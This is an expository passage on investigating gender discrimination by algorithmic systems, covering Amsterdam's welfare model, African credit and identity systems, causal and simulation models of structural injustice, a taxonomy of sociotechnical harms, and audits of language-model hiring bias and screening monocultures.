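Some critics had objected to the aim from the beginning. A council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city in 2022 that the model was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That question is about the city's aim, so it could not be answered by measuring how often the model flagged people wrongly.

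### Credit, moderation and digital identity in Africa

Few organisations are as open as Amsterdam, and many publish nothing that an investigator could analyse. *Data Curation and AI* (2026), a report from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, shows how much investigators can establish with less information. It reviews existing research on three uses of AI in Africa and separates observed outcomes from possible risks and conceptual arguments.

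| Use | Evidence in the report | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | A simulation in which lending models approved fewer businesses with female-associated characteristics | Real lenders' decisions, split by gender |
| Content moderation | Surveys of women who faced online abuse, and studies of how little training data exists in African languages | The share of abuse that a platform's filter misses |
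| Digital identity | Registration figures and interviews about obstacles to registration | The number of women who lost a service as a result |

The credit simulation, by Simon Suwanzy Dzreke and Semefa Elikplim Dzreke, compared invented small businesses with equivalent finances. The approval rate was 37.2 percentage points lower for businesses with characteristics associated with women, such as their sector, their business networks and the language describing their leadership. This shows that proxies for gender could have a large effect, but the researchers chose both the profiles and the models, so the figure does not measure what any actual lender does.

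A field test with real lenders would provide stronger evidence than a test of advertisements, but it would be much harder to run. Anyone can buy an advertisement, while a loan application needs a business with accounts and a credit history, and inventing one could be fraud. Field tests that need only an advertising account are easier to repeat in other countries. Global Witness ran its Facebook tests in six countries, including South Africa and India, with similar results, according to a CNN report on KVIA.

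The evidence on moderation is the least conclusive. More than half of the women surveyed about Kenya's 2022 elections had experienced online abuse or other gender-based violence involving technology. CIPIT acknowledges that such surveys do not show that AI caused the harm. They show who needs protection, but not whether a platform's filter protects women less well than it protects men.

Interviews alone can reveal much of what causes the gender gap in digital identity. In Nigeria, eight million fewer women than men had a national identification number in 2021. World Bank researchers found that women struggled to register because they had childcare and housework to do, had difficulty obtaining documents and, in some cases, needed someone's permission. Travel costs, long waits and informal fees also made registration harder. These obstacles arise before face-recognition software is used, so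 making the software more accurate would not remove them.

Data protection law could provide some of the missing records. CIPIT cites a count of 39 African states with such laws, 34 of which had a regulator. The African Union's Malabo Convention gives people a right to see data about themselves and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but only 20 of the union's 55 members had ratified or acceded to it by February 2026. As in Austria, a lender might avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result.

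It is therefore easier to reuse the five questions in other cases than to find the evidence needed to answer them. Investigators can often find out what an organisation wanted and who struggles to use its service, but without outcome data they cannot say how much of the difference between women and men comes from the AI system.

### Access, cost and the tool's own effect

Even in Europe, access depends heavily on the organisation's goodwill. For an earlier investigation of a welfare algorithm, Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, the model and the code. The group's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that Amsterdam was forthcoming because it was confident that its system was fair. Amsterdam, the best-documented case, is therefore probably untypical, since an organisation that suspects a problem has more reason to refuse access.

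Amsterdam could not legally share individual applicants' records either. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This arrangement could serve as a model for other audits, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly.

Such investigations are slow. The tests on Smart Check took eight months, and the Dutch ruling on Facebook came more than a year after the field tests. A public body's own paperwork is easier to obtain but can mislead. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the advantages of Smart Check and cited the city's bias analysis, which the live trial later contradicted.

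Single cases also cannot show how common a problem is. Investigators tend to choose systems that already look suspicious. One case is enough to prove that a neutral advertisement can reach mostly men, but estimating how often this happens would require a random sample of advertisements.

The hardest task is separating the tool's effect from the organisation's. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you ...* (2026) describes this difficulty in a case where employees claim that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. Managers, budgets and earlier performance reviews could also affect that choice.

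Comparing a tool's results with the organisation's previous practice helps show how much of a disparity predates the tool. The engineering firm's tool put 33 men and 7 women in the top 40, where equal selection rates would have given 30 men and 10 women. Suppose that a year earlier, when recruiters read every CV from a similar pool, they had picked 32 men and 8 women. The shortfall would then have been two women before the firm bought the tool and three afterwards. An investigator who looked only at the tool's results would attribute the whole shortfall to the tool.

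In a better design, the tool would score every new application, but recruiters would see the scores for only a random half. The scores would show how the tool ranks women and men, and comparing recruiters' decisions between the two halves would show how seeing the scores affects those decisions. The firm would need several hundred women among its applicants to detect anything but a large effect.

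Amsterdam's first test was a partial version of this, because it ran the model without letting the results affect anyone. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), says that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. The silent test found bias before it harmed anyone. But after the correction, the test data did not show that the live model would wrongly flag more women than men, so an organisation whose model passes such a test still needs to check the results by gender while the tool is in use.

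## Measuring structural injustice with causal and simulation models

An investigation of the engineering firm could uncover its deduction for career gaps, but would not explain why more women than men have such gaps or predict what would happen if that changed. Researchers use causal and simulation models to study these questions. A causal model specifies which conditions cause which others, and a simulation calculates the consequences, often over many rounds of decisions. In either, a researcher can change one part of the modelled society and examine the effects.

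### Harm without a wrongdoer

The idea of structural injustice has a long history, but Young popularised the term in the 2000s, according to the review article *Structural injustice*. Young's lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) describes Sandy, a sales clerk with two children who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't afford anything suitable near the suburban shopping centre where she works, so she puts her savings towards a car. She then finds a small flat 45 minutes' drive away, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she no longer has the money.

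Sandy has done nothing wrong, and the landlord is following normal practice. Young still considers Sandy's risk of homelessness an injustice, because it has social causes and anyone could have predicted that people like her would face it. It results from ordinary decisions by renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners, many of whom could never trace their part in it.

Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings, such as roads laid out decades ago, that determine people's options. People also sustain structures by adapting to them. Families who move to the suburbs expecting better schools take money out of city neighbourhoods, which makes those neighbourhoods less attractive to the next family.

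Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, uses Young's account to criticise fairness measures that only compare how an algorithm distributes something between groups. In her example, a technology company has driven up rents in a city, and Mandy, a low-paid single mother, faces eviction. The company then offers low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies a standard fairness measure. Mandy gets the maximum amount but still can't afford her rent, so she will probably end up deeper in debt.

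Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, agree that passing such a test does not prove that a system is just, but defend a more modest use for it. No real system gives everyone exactly what they should get, and comparing groups can reveal whether the errors fall more heavily on one of them. A comparison could show, for instance, that the loan algorithm rejects reliable single mothers more often than other reliable applicants, though not why they need the loans.

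### A career gap and three remedies

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally able, apply to a firm. Career gaps appear on the records of 10% of the men and 30% of the women, and the records are accurate. The firm's rule ignores gender. It calls back 50% of applicants without a gap and 20% of those with one, which produces these rates:

- Men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%.
- Women: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

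An auditor who compares men and women with the same record will find no difference. The women's rate is also 87% of the men's, above the four-fifths threshold in the American guidelines. Comparing the overall rates reveals a difference of six percentage points, but an employer who preferred men could produce the same figures.

A causal diagram adds an explanation:

gender → care work → career gap → callback.

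Each arrow is a claim that changing the first item would change the second. There is no arrow straight from gender to callback, because the rule ignores gender. If the diagram is right, the difference in callback rates is the product of two numbers:

(women's gap rate − men's gap rate) × (callback rate without a gap − callback rate with one) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The first number comes from society and the second from the firm. Reducing either to zero would close the difference. The number of women in the data does not appear in the formula, so adding more of them has no effect:

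| Remedy | Men with a gap | Women with a gap | Men's callback rate | Women's callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 47% | 41% |
| Double the women's records in the data | 10% | 30% | 47% | 41% |
| Ignore career gaps, with the same number of callbacks | 10% | 30% | 44% | 44% |
| Reduce women's gaps to the men's level | 10% | 10% | 47% | 47% |
| Divide the existing gaps equally | 20% | 20% | 44% | 44% |

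Rebalancing fails because the data isn't faulty. A developer could alter the records of the firm's past decisions so that applicants with gaps appeared to succeed as often as others, but this would work only by training the tool to follow a different rule.

Changing the rule does not harm the firm here because the applicants are equally able, but it could in a job where the missing years of experience matter. Even if this firm changes its rule, other employers might keep similar ones.

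Changing the causes, for instance through cheaper childcare or a more equal division of care, would help women with every employer, but the firm's rule would still penalise carers of both sexes. The calculation also assumes that the firm keeps its rule while society changes. If as many men as women took career breaks, managers might stop treating a break as a sign of unreliability.

### Measuring people's circumstances

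Most research on fairness compares people by characteristics such as sex and race. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, want researchers to measure the circumstances people live in as well. Their term for a measurable feature of those circumstances is a social determinant, and they set three conditions for it:

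- It describes a setting that many people share, such as a neighbourhood, an institution or a policy.
- Social forces, such as public investment, largely explain why it differs from one setting to another.
- If it is a total or average for a group of people, the group's boundary does not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area meets all three criteria. The postcode itself does not, because it is only a label and a government can't improve it the way it can improve funding. By the same definition, the price of childcare in an applicant's town is a social determinant, but her own career gap is not.

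Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of university admissions to show how a remedy based only on group membership can go wrong. Applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and minority applicants are more likely than others to come from the poor one. Applicants' level of preparation depends only on their region. A selective college reserves a share of its places for minority applicants that is at least equal to their share of all applicants.

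If there are 100 places and the minority makes up 30% of applicants, a quota of one and a half times its share reserves 45 places. The other 70% of applicants compete for 55 places instead of 70. Majority applicants from the poor region went to the same bad schools as their minority neighbours, but they get no reserved places and must compete with better-prepared applicants from the rich region.

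By the theorem, the quota sets a higher bar for these applicants than for minority applicants from the rich region, unless the regions differ enough in how well they prepare students. The larger the quota, the larger this difference must be. Tang and colleagues call the result a paradox, because the quota becomes more likely to create this new disadvantage as the regions become more equal. However, the theorem covers only one kind of harm. A wide gap between the regions' schools may make that harm less likely, but it does much more damage to everyone in the poor region. The model also leaves out discrimination within schools, which a quota might help offset.

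A quota for women could have a similar effect in the career-gap example. The firm could call back 440 people of each sex by adding 30 women without gaps and dropping 30 men. Women with gaps would be no better off, and a man who had taken time off to care for a parent might be among the 30 dropped.

Tang and colleagues also analysed census data from California, dividing the state into areas of at least 100,000 people and ranking them on an index of deprivation. The median income of African American women was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A comparison by race and sex alone would hide this twofold difference. But the figures don't show that the areas caused the difference, since people on low incomes often can't afford to live elsewhere, and an index of deprivation partly reflects residents' incomes.

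Tang and colleagues' second analysis used about 54,000 breast-screening records from an American healthcare system. White women in the most deprived areas were on average over three years older at their first screening than White women in the least deprived areas, although the same guideline applied to both groups. They then simulated first screenings for 10,000 women in a poor region, using either the ages typical of that region or those typical of a rich one. Using the rich region's earlier ages raised the number of early detections by 7%, from about 1,367 to 1,461. They do not claim to have found what delays screening, so the simulation estimates the benefit of removing the delay but does not show how to remove it.

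A proposed measure called social determinant parity compares outcomes between areas with different conditions and tracks them over time. It needs some adaptation for gender. Racial groups often live in different neighbourhoods, but women and men mostly share theirs, so a neighbourhood's overall deprivation can't explain much of the difference between them. The most useful conditions to measure are those that affect women and men differently. For example, a firm could compare mothers' and fathers' callback rates in towns where childcare is cheap with those in towns where it is expensive.

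### Simulating structural interventions

A structural intervention changes the consequences of an algorithm's prediction without changing the prediction itself. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) compares such interventions with changes to a lender's decision rule. Its model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and each applicant has a probability π of paying on time. The lender approves everyone whose probability reaches a cut-off β.

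Applicants whom the lender rejects keep the same probability. If an approved applicant pays on time, the probability rises by *k*, because a good payment record and a home make later payments easier. If the payment is late, it falls by *ck*, where *c* is the severity of the penalty. On average, a loan therefore changes the probability by

π*k* − (1 − π)*ck* = *k*[(1 + *c*)π − *c*].

With *k* at 0.05 and *c* at 2, someone with an 80% chance of paying on time gains two percentage points on average, while someone with a 60% chance loses one. If the penalty *c* falls to 1, the second person gains one point on average from the same loan.

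Zhang and Hosoi prove that if the advantaged group starts with a higher distribution of repayment probabilities, the cut-off that is best for both groups keeps that group ahead. In the cases they describe, a different cut-off either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other. In the long run, some people in each group become certain to repay, while the rest remain below the cut-off because the model includes no way for rejected applicants to recover.

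They then simulate three interventions over 20 rounds: changing the cut-off, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. The last two may also adjust the cut-off. A score ranks the results:

score = −α × (difference between the groups' averages) + (1 − α) × (combined gain in the two averages).

The weight α is the importance a policymaker gives to equality. With α at 0.8, the recommended policy in the simulations was often to change only the cut-off, which narrows the difference by making the advantaged group worse off. With α at 0.2, it was more often to help the disadvantaged group alone. A lower α can favour the disadvantaged group because it puts more emphasis on total gains, and that group often has more to gain. The model also assumes that a given amount of resources cuts the penalty twice as much when it goes to one group instead of two, which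 makes targeted help look better.

The recommendations changed when Zhang and Hosoi used data on Black and White mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. They trained a simple model on earlier borrowers' payment records to predict each applicant's risk of paying late. White applicants had the more favourable distribution of predicted risk. With a penalty below 1, the choice of intervention hardly mattered, because both groups eventually became certain to repay. With a higher penalty and enough resources to reduce it substantially, the best intervention was to reduce the penalty for everyone.

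These results are more an illustration of the model than a forecast of the mortgage market. The prediction of late payment used only four facts about each loan, and the simulation reassessed every household in every round, which no lender does. The data omit people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and so probably understate the racial difference in risk.

The same reasoning applies to career breaks. A firm can change its cut-off for interviews, or it can pay for retraining to reduce the lasting disadvantage of a break. If it offers retraining to all carers, it doesn't need to treat women and men differently, though more women than men would benefit.

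### Would the evidence still predict in a fairer world?

Sometimes a fact about someone accurately predicts an outcome only because of an injustice. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a test for such cases. An investigator works out why the evidence predicts the outcome and whether an unjust process is part of the reason. If so, the investigator imagines a similar world without that process and asks whether the evidence would still predict the outcome. If it wouldn't, the evidence fails the test.

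Loi and colleagues compare past crime records with camera footage as evidence for deciding where to send police patrols. Evidence passes their test if it would still be predictive in a just society. In some neighbourhoods, records of past crime predict future crime because segregation and lack of investment have kept those neighbourhoods poor. These records fail the test because they would lose much of their predictive value without these injustices. Camera footage of a crime passes because it would identify the location in any society. Past crime records from a busy railway station also pass, since crowds attract pickpockets whether or not society is fair.

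Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Unstable housing may predict that a drug will work poorly, because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. Loi and colleagues think a hospital should be wary of refusing treatment on this basis, which would add to the injustice. They think the same prediction is a good reason to offer transport or help with housing, which can reduce the injustice.

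In the worked example, career gaps are unrelated to ability, so the firm has no evidence to test. Suppose that in another firm, applicants with a gap are more likely to resign within five years of being hired. If they resign because childcare is too expensive and their partners do little of the care, the gap fails the test. The firm should hesitate to reject these applicants, and it has a reason to offer them flexible hours. If a gap instead predicts that someone doesn't know the latest design software, it passes the test, because anyone who spends two years away from the job may fall behind.

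The test's result can depend on which injustice the investigator removes. If women and men shared care equally but childcare remained expensive, a career gap would still predict resignations, though gaps would no longer be more common among women. The gap would fail the test only if the imagined world also had affordable childcare. Investigators therefore need an agreed account of what is unjust before they can apply the test.

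### Recommendations on a social network

A system can disadvantage a group without using any facts about its members. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that inequality can arise from how an algorithm interacts with the shape of a network, not only from biased data. On a professional networking site, for example, a simple recommender suggests people whom a user's contacts follow. If eight of an engineer's contacts follow Mark and three follow Anna, it suggests Mark, which increases his lead in followers.

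Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (*Link recommendations*, 2022) tested five recommenders that used only data on who was connected to whom. They generated artificial networks of 1,000 accounts, usually with 30% in a minority group, and varied how strongly each group preferred to follow its own members. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top recommendation and unfollowed another account at random. They then measured the minority's share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank, a measure of importance that gives more weight to links from important accounts.

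Four of the five recommenders made popular accounts more popular. Three of these usually left the minority's visibility about the same, but they reduced it more often than they increased it. The losses were greatest when members of each group preferred to follow members of the other. The fifth recommender, Node2Vec, spread followers more evenly and had smaller effects on the minority in either direction. It still reduced the minority's visibility in some networks, so changing the recommender is not guaranteed to help.

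A ranking can also disadvantage a minority before any recommendations change the network. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) found that the minority tended to be scarce in the top ranks when the majority preferred its own members, and was over-represented when the majority preferred to follow the minority. A group that was scarce in the top 5% often remained so in the top 80%. If women were such a minority on an engineering network, a recruiter who read twice as many profiles from the top of the list would still see too few of them.

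Deleting gender from the profiles would change nothing, because these algorithms never use it. Both studies used artificial networks with only two groups, and Ferrara and colleagues assumed that users accept every recommendation. The studies show that connections alone can produce the effect, but its size on a real site remains unknown.

### Contested diagrams and missing variables

Every model in this field depends on disputed claims. Someone who thinks that women simply prefer to spend more time with their children could accept every number in the career-gap example and still deny that the cause is unjust. The callback rates would be the same whether or not the cause is unjust, so they can't settle the disagreement.

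A causal diagram at least shows the disagreement over why women took career breaks, and a modeller can check which conclusions hold on either view. Ignoring career gaps would equalise callback rates whether women took breaks by choice or from necessity. Cheaper childcare would reduce the number of breaks only if childcare prices were part of the reason women took them. Researchers could test this by comparing towns before and after a subsidy.

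Tang and colleagues point out that most causal diagrams in fairness research describe one person at a time, although people also affect their surroundings. If many mothers in a town return to work, their earnings may support new nurseries, which help other mothers return. Standard diagrams cannot represent this feedback loop, and standard methods assume that a change for one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. Tang and colleagues call for models with separate layers for individuals and communities, but do not provide a finished one.

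Models may also omit important conditions. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) describes structural inequality as an unmeasured influence on both people's characteristics and their outcomes. A hospital could treat the same share of every group and still fail some patients, for instance because its staff distrust certain groups' requests for pain relief. Kuhlman and colleagues doubt that one extra variable could capture this influence, since it can affect decisions at many points.

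Better data would solve part of this problem. Tang and colleagues note that many standard datasets for fairness research, including a widely used collection of census incomes, contain no addresses. They propose keeping exact addresses under restricted access and giving researchers neighbourhood measures instead. A modeller can try a range of plausible values for conditions that nobody has measured and report whether the preferred remedy changes.

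### Treating gender as a switch

Many causal tests of fairness ask whether a decision would have been different if the person's sex or race had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticised this approach in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), and Loi and colleagues discuss their argument in relation to race. Race affects where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they can get, so it makes little sense to change it and hold these constant.

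The engineer with two years out of work illustrates the same difficulty for gender. If she had been a man, she might never have taken the break. A test that changes her sex but keeps the break compares her with an unusual man, and the firm's rule treats the two alike. If the test also removes the break, the researcher has to decide what else about her life would have been different.

Loi and colleagues avoid the switch by imagining a world without a particular unjust process, instead of a person with a different identity. The remedies in the career-gap example likewise change the rule or the number of breaks and leave everyone's gender as it is. Critics could reply that removing segregation or the unequal division of care would also change everything else. Loi and colleagues answer that some connections clearly don't depend on injustice, such as the one between an event and a camera's image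 of it. They accept that nobody can be certain about an imagined world, but argue that reasonable confidence is enough. This argument is more convincing for a single policy, such as a childcare subsidy that other countries have tried, than for a world without any gender inequality.

### Political choices inside the numbers

A model's recommendation can depend on a value judgement even when it looks like a technical result. In Zhang and Hosoi's simulations, changing α can change the recommended policy, and no data can determine the right α. Zhang and Hosoi therefore report results for three values of α, so readers can see what each priority would lead to. They reject equality as the only aim because a policymaker could achieve it by harming the advantaged group and helping nobody.

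The choice of which remedies to compare is easier to overlook. The lending model includes penalties and cut-offs but not the price of housing, so it can't be used to evaluate building more homes, which might help Sandy and Mandy most. Kasirzadeh warns that companies may use a narrow technical fix to appear just without addressing the source of the problem. Following Young, she asks who has the power to change a structure, who benefits from it, who has an interest in changing it and which groups could organise to do so. A modeller who asks these questions first is more likely to include remedies outside the algorithm, such as changes to a town's childcare budget.

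## Choosing a method for a given harm

Counting pronouns in a corpus will not show whether an employer turned an applicant down unfairly, and comparing an employer's hiring rates will not show how a model describes women. An investigator therefore has to decide which harm to look for before choosing a method. Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, offer a broad list to choose from. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms into five types:

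- Representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group, and denying people the chance to describe their own identity.
- Allocative harms are losses of opportunity or money.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works less well for some people, who then feel excluded, have to make extra effort or lose the benefit of using it.
- Interpersonal harms include stalking, loss of privacy or control, and damage to health.
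- Social system harms affect whole societies, for example by spreading false information or deepening economic inequality.

Shelby and colleagues treat worse service as a separate type of harm, whereas the list that Ghosh and Wilson repeat counts it as representational. The types overlap, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one type in about 80% of the articles they reviewed. Their sources are mainly Western and in English, and they warn that a ready-made list can stop people from imagining harms it leaves out.

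The list describes what happens to people but not where the cause lies. The table below covers five harms at different depths.

| Harm | Question to ask | Suitable method | Access needed | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence from the data (representational) | Which women are missing, and by what standard? | A datasheet, then a dataset audit | The data, and a record of what its creators removed | Whether the labels are right, and what the model does with the data |
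| Stereotyped output (representational) | Does the system describe women and men with the same record differently? | Paired prompts, a count of the descriptions and a reading of some of them | Permission to run the model, plus its training data if the aim is to find the source | Whether the descriptions influence anyone's decision |
| Unequal errors (quality of service) | How often does the system get women wrong, and how often men? | Error rates by gender | The system's results, each person's gender and a reliable record of the right answer | Whether the system predicts the right thing |
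| Unfair allocation by one organisation (allocative) | Who gets the job or benefit, and which rule decides it? | Paired applications, and an investigation of rules and outcomes | The working system, its settings and the final decisions | Whether accurate records reflect an earlier injustice |
| Disadvantage repeated across many organisations (social system) | Do the same people lose everywhere, and why? | Records that follow people between organisations, and a causal model to compare remedies | Data from several organisations or their shared supplier | What happened to people who had stopped applying |

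Interpersonal harm has no row in the table because these methods would mostly miss it. Shelby and colleagues give the example of a woman whose car's air conditioning switched off as she drove. She then learned that a second person was connected to the car through its app. An investigator would hear of such a case only from the people involved.

### A screening tool and the first three harms

The engineering firm's CV-ranking tool could cause every harm in the table. Absence is the easiest to check for, because the developer only has to count the women, and the women with career breaks, among the past applicants whose CVs trained the tool.

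Detecting stereotyped output requires testing the model. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 anonymised CVs into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, pronouns and other signs of identity, including descriptive words such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five language models then wrote short hiring recommendations, which described women with more words for warmth and men with more words for assertiveness.

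Much of this difference came from the models repeating words in the CVs. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns. Only one of 16 comparisons of warmth and assertiveness showed a significant difference, and it ran against the stereotype. A firm that wants to know whether its tool adds stereotypes should therefore test it on CVs that differ only in these details.

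Unequal errors are harder to measure in hiring than in speech recognition, where anyone can check a transcript against the recording. A firm learns how well its recruits perform, but not how well rejected applicants would have performed. From its records, it can identify poor hires of either gender, but it can't tell whether it wrongly rejects more good women than good men. To estimate that, it could interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants and hire some of them.

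### Audits of applicant screening

Researchers test a model for unfair allocation by giving it applications that differ only in signs of gender or race and comparing the results. They adapted this method from labour economists, who have long used it to test employers. Audits of models have found preferences both for men and for women.

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe an audit they published in 2024 that mostly found a preference for men. They combined 554 CVs with 80 first names and used three embedding models to measure how similar each CV was to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They selected the most similar 10% of CVs for each job. Of 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, 14 favoured men's names (51.9%), three favoured women's (11.1%) and ten showed no significant difference. These percentages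 are shares of tests rather than applicants, so they do not measure the size of the advantage.

Audits of chat models' ratings or decisions have mostly found a bias in favour of women. An, Huang and colleagues (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned qualifications and names that signalled gender and race. All five models scored women higher. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, women's average advantage was about 0.45 points, but Black men scored 0.30 points below White men.

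Such small differences matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted applicants who scored 80 or more, as about 35% did, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would raise Black women's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4 points, and lower Black men's by 1.4 points. An audit that compared only women with men would miss the penalty for Black men.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). The researchers tested 11 models, and the result held when they reworded the instructions or removed interview transcripts, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*. In *JobFair* (2024), seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

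A larger audit suggests that the direction of the bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 13 models would invite fictional applicants to a telephone interview, using 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman with the same qualifications. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so men's invitation rate was 1.92 percentage points higher. It treated both alike in the other 95% of pairs. Ten of the 12 later models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and the other two showed no clear preference.

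The newest audit again found an advantage for men, this time in pay. Keita and colleagues asked their five models to estimate a salary for each CV, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Descriptive words caused part of the gap. With those words held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

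### Why the audits disagree

Post-training is one likely reason for the preference for women. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to correct bias produced it, and Gao and colleagues explain the reversal after 2023 in a similar way. Neither audit tested this explanation by comparing a model before and after post-training.

The age of the model cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. These two studies may have used different versions of the model, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of a single version, one of which found extensive gender bias in CV screening and the other none.

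The type of output a model has to produce may matter as much as the model's age. Keita and colleagues suggest this as a reason why studies disagree, but they did not test it. A model asked about salary may predict what employers pay, and men earn more on average. A model asked whom to interview has to make a recommendation, which post-training is more likely to have influenced. Embedding models don't write answers, so training that discourages stereotyped answers may have little effect on their similarity scores.

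The job advertisement can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose profiles differed only in gender. Assertive language in an advertisement, such as "competitive", lowered women's ratings, and cooperative language partly reversed the drop. The job titles changed with the language, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the type of job may explain part of this effect. Still, an employer that uses one program to draft advertisements and another to rank applicants should test them together.

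Counting words in a corpus would not have predicted these results. Most recent chat models favour women in interview decisions, even though most occupations in Dolma appear mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the number of female characters in OLMo 3, although the data for the first stage of post-training contained only slightly more female words than male ones.

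Word counts in a model's training data do not imply that the model will prefer men. How often "engineer" appears near "he" shows who has the job in the text, not whether the writer would hire a woman or what she would earn. Wilson and Caliskan found that the gaps in their tests did not necessarily match the make-up of the workforce. If a model favours women on one question and men on another, a single count from its training data cannot predict both.

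### How the employer defines a good hire

Paired tests show how a tool treats two similar applicants, but not whether it rewards the right qualities. If the tool was trained on an employer's own examples of good employees, the qualities it rewards depend on whom the employer chose.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real screening results from pymetrics, a company whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database, which defined a good hire as someone who played the games like existing staff.

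If an engineering firm gave pymetrics 45 men and five women as example employees, an investigator would ask whether they were the firm's best engineers or just the people earlier managers had hired. Swapping applicants' names couldn't answer this, because the model uses how they play the games, not their names. The investigator would need the list of chosen employees, the reasons for choosing them and evidence that the games predict good work. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, but that doesn't show that resembling current staff is a sensible standard.

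### Who reviews the rejections

Employers often describe screening tools as advising human recruiters. On average, pymetrics recommended against 41.8% of applications, and Bommasani and colleagues consider this equivalent to rejection. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all.

A recruiter who reviews applications may still follow an AI tool's advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with advice from a simulated AI system that favoured some racial groups. Participants followed moderately biased advice up to 90% of the time. Deference to advice that favours men could be weaker or stronger, but the result is a good reason to require evidence that human review works before accepting it as a safeguard.

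The engineering firm could produce that evidence from its own records by checking how many CVs ranked below 40th a recruiter reads, how many of those applicants get an interview, and whether these numbers differ between women and men. At present nobody reads those CVs, so no one can correct the tool's mistakes.

### Repeated rejection by shared models

An employer can check its own tool carefully and still miss a harm that appears only across employers. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four will get four rejections. If all four use the same model with the same criteria, 50% will, even though each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases.

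Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar systems an algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by Bommasani and others, predicted that systems with shared components would more often give the same people the same results. Competing suppliers might still build their products on the same language model.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the prediction on pymetrics data covering about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against the same person at several employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. These rates were significantly higher than the researchers calculated they would be if each position kept its own rejection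 rate but decisions were independent across positions.

The study also found 42 models that were each used by more than one company. An applicant was guaranteed the same score at every company that used the same model, but few people applied to two such companies. Most repeated rejections therefore came from different models that judged the same games in similar ways.

For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections were no more concentrated than expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers that judge ability well will tend to reject the same weak applicants even without a common supplier, so monoculture may not explain all of the difference between the two datasets.

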